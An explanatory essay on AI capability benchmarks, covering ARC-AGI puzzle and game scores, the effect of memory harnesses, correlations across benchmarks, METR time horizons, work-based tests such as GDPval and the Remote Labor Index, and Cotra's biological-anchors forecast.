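In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models that reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7% on the original puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize had a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, nearly ready. It uses the same kind of grid, but its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence, and people need about five minutes for each. ARC Prize (2025) reported that at launch, language models without reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits.

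| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Program search | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | Test-time training | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, with the most computation | 87.5% | – |
| May 2025 | Best reasoning models | – | about 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | – | 54% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
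| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The figures for 2020 and for test-time training come from the competitions, which use a more closely guarded set of puzzles than the tests of commercial models, so small differences between rows mean little. Some of the progress also came from spending more money. ARC Prize put the cost of Poetiq's system at $30 per puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5.

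### Why the puzzle scores rose

ARC Prize gives two explanations in *ARC-AGI-3*. One is that reasoning at test time allowed models to truly adapt. A model that reasons at length can try a rule on the examples, see that it fails and try another. Base models that answer without such reasoning still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although they had far more training than the models of 2020.

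The other explanation is that training on many similar puzzles inflated the scores. A developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles would closely resemble one in the training data, so the model would hardly need to adapt.

ARC Prize cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. It gave the model puzzles as arrays of digits, without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which colour each digit stood for. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the right colours for those digits.

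The model must have learned the colour code in training, but it could have picked it up from a few web pages, as the puzzles have been public since 2019. Knowing the code doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of imitation puzzles, or how many points such training would have added. The team that won the 2025 competition trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on artificial puzzles, combined this with test-time training, and scored 24%. Practice on similar puzzles may therefore help, but it probably isn't enough for a score above 90% without the reasoning ability of a much larger model.

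Both explanations could be right, and Chollet's formula suggests how they fit together. Millions of practice puzzles count as experience, so a model that scored 90% after such practice would have shown less intelligence than one that scored 90% without it. Outsiders cannot apply the formula, because they don't know what the developers trained on.

ARC Prize also argued that reasoning models succeed only where the base model already knows the domain and a program can check the answers exactly, whereas human reasoning is not limited by domain knowledge. The claim about humans seems too strong. The studies of transfer found that people's trained skills also transfer little beyond tasks similar to those they practised, and few people could reason well about a contract without knowing any law.

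### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games, each with at least six levels, on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player the rules, what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to discover these by playing. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game, LS20, in which the player carries a symbol and must alter it by touching markers until it matches a target. Moving uses energy, and each refuelling station works only once.

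The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also had a test for novelty. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as separate programs for each, the games were probably too similar. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and use different mechanics, so that practising on the public games gives less of an advantage.

Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

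The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with a human. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. For each completed level, the system scores (*h*/*a*)², where *a* is its number of actions and *h* is roughly the median number among the people who completed that level. Later levels have more weight. Suppose a game has six levels with weights from 1 to 6, and the human figure is always 10 actions:

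| Level | Weight | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 to 6 | 15 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the game score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1875)/21, or about 8%. The system completed half the levels, but later levels count for more, and squaring increases the penalty for wasted moves. Even at human speed on all three levels, it would have scored only 6/21, or 29%. A system can therefore have some understanding of a game and still score very low.

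When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives a score of 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6, under rules that compared systems with the second-best of ten people. ARC Prize then switched to comparing systems with the median person, an easier standard, and Opus 4.6's score rose to 0.50%.

### How the early models failed

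ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games and the reasoning behind the moves. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. Coding agents compared the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but could not turn this into a plan. In one game, Opus discovered that one key rotated a container and another poured paint. It never worked out that it should copy a pattern in the corner of the screen by rotating the container and then pouring.

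The models also treated new games like old ones. GPT-5.5 played LS20 as if it were Breakout, and both models wasted moves on ideas from Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and other games. DORA transferred what it learned in Breakout to Pong by matching relations between objects, whereas these models seem to have matched appearances, so knowledge of other games sometimes made them play worse.

A model could win a level without working out its rules. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click moved its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake did not matter. The next level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept acting on the same theory and never recovered.

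According to ARC Prize, Opus quickly settled on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had the right idea more often but did not commit to it. In a game about mirrors, GPT-5.5 identified the reflection, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The test software may have caused some of this indecision, because it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move.

### What the model remembers between moves

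OpenAI raised this problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Under ARC Prize's standard harness, the model could see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The model had to work out the game again at each move, much like the schoolteacher who can form no new memories and has only her notebook.

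OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grew too long, it had the model summarise the older parts instead of losing them (compaction). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI regards the lower score as misleading because it uses both new settings in its products and trains its models to work with them.

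By then, scores under the standard harness were rising quickly too. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on the private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). A small part of the early rise may come from a change to the test's prompt. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to pass notes forward, and ARC Prize did not retest six earlier models with it because of the cost.

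On 3 September, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under both conditions. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
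|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. With the Standard harness it mattered a lot, but Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, the table supports OpenAI's view that poor memory was holding the models back.

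TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between their scores under the Standard harness, 62.7% and 7.8%. TNW also argues that OpenAI sells a model, while the 99.9% came from a model plus the software around it, though any developer can use the same settings.

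Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he drew this distinction in response to OpenAI's July results, and interprets it as a concession that ARC Prize's own test had put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and now publishes both results.

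For the question of strong AI, the higher score seems the better guide to what Astra can do, because people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and the Provider Adapter gives the model no hints about the games. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies. Astra improved greatly on GPT-5.6 Sol by both measures, scoring 62.7% to Sol's 7.8% under the Standard harness and 99.9% to Sol's 38.3% with memory, even though Sol's 38.3% came from the easier public games.

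With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a clear difference between people and machines. Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand it had invented, recording the positions and lengths of objects and the order of planned moves. But its best score cost roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

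Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. The list has one figure per model and does not include the harness used to produce it.

On the same list, some models do well on the puzzles but badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. These models may have learned to solve grid puzzles without learning to explore, or they may be worse at keeping track of a long game.

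### Software built for the games

Harnesses of the kind Chollet rules out can greatly raise scores without showing much about the model. ARC Prize tested Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers had developed using three public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but on a fifth the model scored 0% with or without it.

Schema, a harness built by Zeng, Wang and their team, is harder to dismiss. It has the model write the game's rules as a computer program and check the program against every move so far. The model can then use the program to search for a plan without using up real moves. When the game does something the program did not predict, the harness stops the plan and the model revises its rules. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% with Schema. In a separate test on ten hard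 games, another model scored 72.9% with Schema, 58.8% when written notes replaced the program, and 52.4% when plans could continue after a failed prediction.

ARC Prize does not accept scores on public games as evidence of progress, because developers may have designed their software with those games in mind. However, Schema also helped on two other tests, so it probably contains a method useful beyond ARC-AGI-3. Schema gave the models a way to apply abilities they already had.

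### Hidden rules in text

Part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 may come from its visual format. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) rewrote five of the public games so that each position was a short string of characters instead of a large grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the private games, completed every level of all five. It took an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost equal.

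This is good evidence that the early scores understated what models could work out, but it does not show that vision was the main obstacle. The text versions could not reproduce the spatial logic of the originals exactly. Battleday and colleagues' harness also kept the model's reasoning between moves, which ARC Prize's did not, so the model's memory changed as well as the format. ARC Prize argues that models can read the grids well enough, because Opus 4.6 won on them when given the right handwritten strategy.

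DiG-bench has 70 new text games whose rules and goals the player must discover. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, voles run away from beetles. Many games include a "creative mode" in which the player can experiment freely. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, the test does not penalise extra steps. Every game had at least one player who won it at the first attempt, but the players were mostly people who enjoy puzzles, and some games took them over an hour.

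Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When Battleday and colleagues told it the rules but gave it no advice on strategy, it won 69. The games therefore mainly test whether a model can discover rules, and much less whether it can use them. Opus 5 was the strongest of the models they tested on the full set, with 50 wins. On the 21 public games, Astra won 19 at maximum effort with a basic harness and all 21 with Schema.

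Results on DiG-bench also suggest that success on ARC-AGI-3 may not extend to other games. The Prime Agent harness had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Opus 5, but on the hardest two levels of DiG-bench it did no better than Opus 5 with a basic harness.

### What passing shows

ARC Prize said before Astra that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not call Astra AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Work in a billing office has none of these features. Insurers change their rules, a mistake may come to light months later, and there is no signal that a task is complete.

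Passing is still a considerable achievement. Unless the private games leaked, a system that wins them in fewer moves than most people need cannot have memorised the solutions. It must have learned each game's rules from very little experience of that game. In Chollet's terms, this is at least broad generalisation.

How far the models' efficient learning extends beyond these games depends on what they practised in training. The score includes only a model's moves in the game, not its training. DeepMind's AdA learned new games quickly, but only after an enormous amount of practice in the same simulator. If developers trained their models on thousands of games resembling ARC-AGI-3, the models may learn efficiently only in games like these.

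Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize instead credits the model's stronger logical reasoning.

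Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train models on so many environments that new short games often fall between ones the models already know. If so, Mechanize's forecast of a jump in generalisation would be partly right, though only within one family of tasks. To test whether the generalisation extends further, a developer would have to train one model with such games and another without them, then compare how quickly the two learn something quite different, such as an unfamiliar accounting system.

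Broader tests do not suggest that Astra improved as much elsewhere as it did at the games. TNW reported that, at Astra's launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on an index that combines many kinds of task, the same score as the model it replaced. (The firm rebuilt the index the next day with harder tasks.) Astra did better than its predecessor at long pieces of knowledge work and made fewer factual errors, but it did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

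## Whether abilities rise together across domains

If language models generalise broadly, a model that improves at one kind of work should improve at most others too, and Astra's mixed results outside the games would be an exception. Researchers check this by comparing models' scores on several benchmarks to see whether the models that do well on one also do well on the rest.

AI models' abilities mostly rise together across domains. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

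Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart score differently on almost any task, so benchmarks with a few results spread over a long period will tend to agree. The correlation would be more informative if all the models were the same age.

### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and tried to predict every score in the table from a single number for each model. Their formula is

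score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases, and is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

Ho and colleagues estimate *C* at 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Suppose these two models take two invented benchmarks, an easier one with *D* = 1.5 and α = 2, and a harder one with *D* = 2.5 and α = 3. GPT-4's predicted score on the harder benchmark is σ(3 × (1.60 − 2.5)) = σ(−2.7), or about 6%. The other scores follow in the same way:

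| | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 61% |

As long as the slopes are positive, the formula ranks the models in the same order on every benchmark. If GPT-4 beat GPT-5 on the harder benchmark, one capability number per model could not fit both columns, and each model would need at least two.

Nobody knows these numbers beforehand, so Ho and colleagues started with guesses and had a computer adjust them until the predictions were as close as possible to 1,324 real scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This also lets them compare two models that have no benchmark in common, provided other models' scores link the benchmarks.

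On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

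The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method with continually updated data. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives the index's two fixed points as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. The distances between scores depend on the formula, as they do with IQ, according to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. A rise from 130 to 140 is therefore not necessarily the same improvement as one from 140 to 150.

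A single scale of ability works less well once it includes people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds several levels of human performance, but some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for models, so no single difficulty value can describe them. This matters for strong AI because the relative difficulty of tasks could be similar across models and still be very different for people.

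### How much one factor explains

Psychologists have studied similar tables of people's test scores for over a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Psychologists usually measure such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people.

Ilić and Gignac applied this approach to language models early on, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that their sample was 591 models. But Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence (AGI). They thought that similar benchmarks might have inflated it,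 and that true AGI should be evident in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

Newer studies also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks.

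Such percentages depend partly on the number of tests. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, and each counts equally, the first principal component (the weighted sum that captures the most variance) explains (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. With *r* = 0.5, that is 75% for two tests, 60% for five and 51% for forty. A high percentage from a few benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence that abilities rise together than the same percentage from dozens.

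The results also depend on the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* says its result suggests that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* objects that factor analysis needs tests covering most relevant abilities, and that psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for humans. It contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single factor with a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

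Late in 2025, Epoch AI ran its own analysis of the data behind its index in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component explains about half the variance, and every benchmark listed for it has a positive weight of similar size. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which could have strengthened the first component a little because it assumes that models that are alike on some tests are alike on the others.

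The second component was only borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to understanding video and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which is why Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

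### Why scores can rise together without transfer

A strong general factor does not show that training in one domain helps in another. Suppose a company trains its models on mathematics, law and music, and nothing learned in one subject helps with the others. In the first year it spends $1 million on data for each subject, and its model scores 20% on the test in each subject. The next year it spends $10 million on each, and the new model scores 50% on all three tests. The scores rise together perfectly, but only because the company increased its spending on all three subjects.

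Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both.

Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, still showed the pattern. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, Opus 4.7 almost matched GPT-5.5 at operating a computer. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, Opus 4.7 scored 22.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 35.4%. Google's Gemini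 3.1 Pro scored only 16.7%, so Claude was weak at mathematics only compared with OpenAI's models.

Progress in a domain that no developer had targeted would be better evidence for the deep world. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders because they can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what it trained on. Epoch AI also suspects that new benchmarks get attention mainly when leading models do badly on them, which would make the published ones a biased sample. A developer could avoid both problems by deliberately leaving a domain out of training, as in the controlled experiments with mathematics and conversation.

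Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, offer some indirect evidence. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well language models did over 6,000 job tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. They report that most improvement was broad and continuous, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few tasks at a time. One might expect such jumps if abilities were separate and developers worked on different tasks at different times.

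Developers are unlikely to have prepared training data for each of those 6,000 tasks, so some skill probably carried over between them. But the researchers included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, and many of these must involve the same few activities, such as summarising a document or drafting a letter. Training a model on those activities would improve its scores across hundreds of occupations. The study therefore supports transfer within office writing but provides no evidence about other kinds of task.

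### Time horizons in different domains

Correlations show whether the same models do best in every domain, but not how good they are in each. A model could be the best at both programming and video editing, yet be excellent at the first and useless at the second. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a measure called the time horizon, which allows levels to be compared. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

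METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the measurement to nine existing benchmarks. In programming, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months.

When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, at a couple of minutes, but grew at a similar rate. If one domain is 50 times behind another and both double every four months, the weaker one needs five to six doublings, or about 23 months, to reach the stronger one's present level. METR likewise puts computer use about two years behind. As long as the rates stay equal, the ratio between the domains stays constant, although the weaker one keeps reaching levels the stronger one has passed.

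Driving improved much more slowly. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, measured by how long it drove before a person had to take over, doubled about every 20 months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time, so the gap was widening. But Tesla's software is separate from the language models, so its slow progress does not show that any one system was uneven across domains. METR thinks Waymo, which did not publish suitable data, was probably far ahead of Tesla.

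A time horizon made little sense for questions about videos, because a video's length had little effect on difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A question about a long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip.

METR found exponential or faster growth in every domain it examined, but warns that the individual estimates are noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts. One METR researcher timed himself on 28 of the mathematics problems, and estimated times for one programming test from his memory of practising for job interviews. Benchmarks are usually easy to score and therefore easy to train on, so AI may improve faster in domains that have benchmarks than in those that don't. METR notes that the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations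 in the United States, were mostly missing from the benchmarks.

Computer use has since improved a lot. In 2025, METR cited a finding that clicking in the wrong place contributed to more than 75% of a sample of failures on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. People had completed about 72% of the original tasks. On a revised version of the test, OpenAI reports 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 78.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. A large gap can apparently close quickly when it depends on one weak skill that developers can train, though these scores don't measure performance on tasks longer than those in the test.

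### Tests based on paid work

OpenAI built GDPval to cover more of the economy. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a medical equipment customer. Other experts compare a model's result with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

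Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI that instead uses jobs clients had already paid for. Its 240 projects came from freelancers on the Upwork platform and include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, so it too covers only part of a freelancer's job.

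The two tests therefore use a similar standard, but the scores are very different:

| | GDPval, wins and ties | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.25% |
| Best system in the first results (2025) | 47% | 2.5% |
| Best published score in these sources | 84.9% | 15.8% |

CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47% in the first GDPval results. Manus, an agent product, was the best system on the Remote Labor Index when the index launched, and Claude Fable 5 was the best in July 2026.

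Some of the rise on the Remote Labor Index came from better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first systems had one hour per project and little useful software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that the newest systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

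Remote Labor Index projects take people an average of 29 hours, compared with 7 hours for GDPval tasks, according to Brand and Burnham, but this difference does not seem to explain the low scores. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some hours-long jobs in minutes. The Center therefore concludes that time horizons do not suit this kind of work.

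The type of output seems more important. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks delivered as office documents, whereas most freelance projects produce visual or audio work. When Scale Labs examined failed projects, 45.6% had poor or amateurish quality and 35.7% were incomplete. Models also had trouble recognising such faults. An automated judge, tuned to match human ratings of earlier models, passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude, which a judge could only notice by opening the file.

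Brand and Burnham point out that each GDPval task comes with the information it needs and allows no discussion with a client or colleague, so the higher scores do not mean that models can do 85% of office work. The schoolteacher in the billing office would have to find out which information was missing and whom to ask. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change how people do these jobs, with more delegating and checking, rather than replace the workers.

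### Whether the gaps are closing

GPT-5.5's two scores in the table are probably the clearest measurement of uneven ability, because both come from the same model. It matched or beat professionals on more than four in five office tasks, but on only one in sixteen freelance projects.

Whether the gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is shrinking depends on how one measures it. In percentage points, it more than doubled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, from about 37 to 79. But percentage points are a poor guide when one score is near zero, because a model must improve a lot before that score rises much. Odds, the number of successes per failure, are a better measure. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a given gain in capability multiplies the odds on each benchmark by a fixed factor, which is the same for benchmarks with the same slope. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the odds rose about ninefold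 on GDPval and fourfold on the Remote Labor Index.

The gap also grew by this measure, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5's 1.67% is only four projects out of 240. If it had completed two, the odds of success on the freelance projects would have risen about eightfold, nearly as much as on GDPval. Fable 5 later did much better on the freelance projects, so the gap may also vary a lot between companies.

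Newer models are still uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. Yet Astra passed only 42.6% of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%, only four more tasks. Its average score was 77.4%, so it apparently completed much of the work on many tasks that it failed. Both models had nearly mastered the games in ARC-AGI-3.

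Some gaps have closed, such as the one in everyday computer use, but there is no good evidence that ability is becoming more even overall. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. An average such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can keep rising while some abilities stay far behind, but strong AI needs nearly all abilities. METR adds that the date of full automation will probably depend on the last skills that models acquire, which have the fewest benchmarks.

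## What forecasts assume about generalisation

If the date of full automation depends on when AI learns the last skills it needs, a forecaster has to assume something about whether each of those skills will need its own training or carry over from others. Few forecasts discuss this assumption at length, but it can change their dates by years.

### One second of feedback or one week

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted a report that uses estimates about brains and evolution to forecast "transformative AI", which would make the economy grow ten times faster. As she told Filan (2021) in an interview, such a system could still have gaps in its abilities, so the bar is a little lower than for strong AI.

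Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train one such model with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford it. Nobody knows the first number, so she used six "biological anchors" as rough guides. Three of them assume a network that does about as much computation per second as a human brain. For these, the training computation is roughly

*C* = *F* × *H* × *D*,

where *F* is the computation per subjective second and *D* is the number of data points. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, meaning how long the model has to act before its developer can tell whether it did well.

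Cotra's examples of a data point differ in how long feedback takes. A language model gets feedback on each word it predicts, and a StarCraft player finds out after a ten-minute game whether it won. A student may work on a hard problem for an hour before checking the answer. In evolution, feedback comes only after an animal has lived long enough to reproduce or fail to.

A week contains 604,800 seconds. If a model needs feedback on week-long tasks instead of one-second tasks, and *F* and *D* stay the same, the training computation rises by a factor of 604,800, or about 19 doublings. How many years that adds depends on how fast effective compute grows. (Effective compute is the computation a developer can afford, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.) Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the growth Cotra expected and a later estimate based on data from 2020 to 2025:

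| Growth in effective compute | Doublings per year | Years to cover the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times a year (expected) | 1.8 | 10.4 |
| 10.7 times a year (later estimate) | 3.4 | 5.6 |

In this model, generalisation from short tasks to long ones reduces the difference. Suppose a system learns most of what it needs from one-second tasks, and only one data point in a thousand has to be a week long. The average data point then takes about 606 seconds, which is 9 doublings above one second instead of 19. At the growth rate Cotra expected, the difference shrinks from ten years to five. If skill carried over completely, there would be no difference.

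*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* makes the same argument in general terms. A developer can do most of the training on short tasks and then use a little data from the long task, so putting the long task's length directly into the formula gives too high an answer. According to the post, models will probably still need some training at longer lengths.

### Cotra's weights and how they have held up

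Cotra did not claim to know the right value of *H*, and called her choice of weights the most subjective part of the exercise. Epoch AI's summary of her report gives these figures for the three anchors that use it, with computation in arithmetic operations:

| Anchor | Feedback after | Typical training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
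| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |

She leaned towards longer horizons because developers had been moving that way. In 2015, agents playing Atari games considered only about the next seven seconds. By 2020, agents for Dota and StarCraft considered the next five to ten minutes. She also noted that developers can shorten the horizon of a naturally long task by rewarding steps towards the goal, though someone has to know which steps those are.

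Another of her anchors assumes that a model could learn as efficiently as a growing child. It needs far less computation than the others, around 10^28 operations, but Cotra gave it a weight of only 5%, reasoning that machine-learning models had always taken longer than people to learn a task. The remaining 30% covered two other anchors, one based on the genome and one on evolution, and the chance that every anchor was too low. Her forecasting model gave a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

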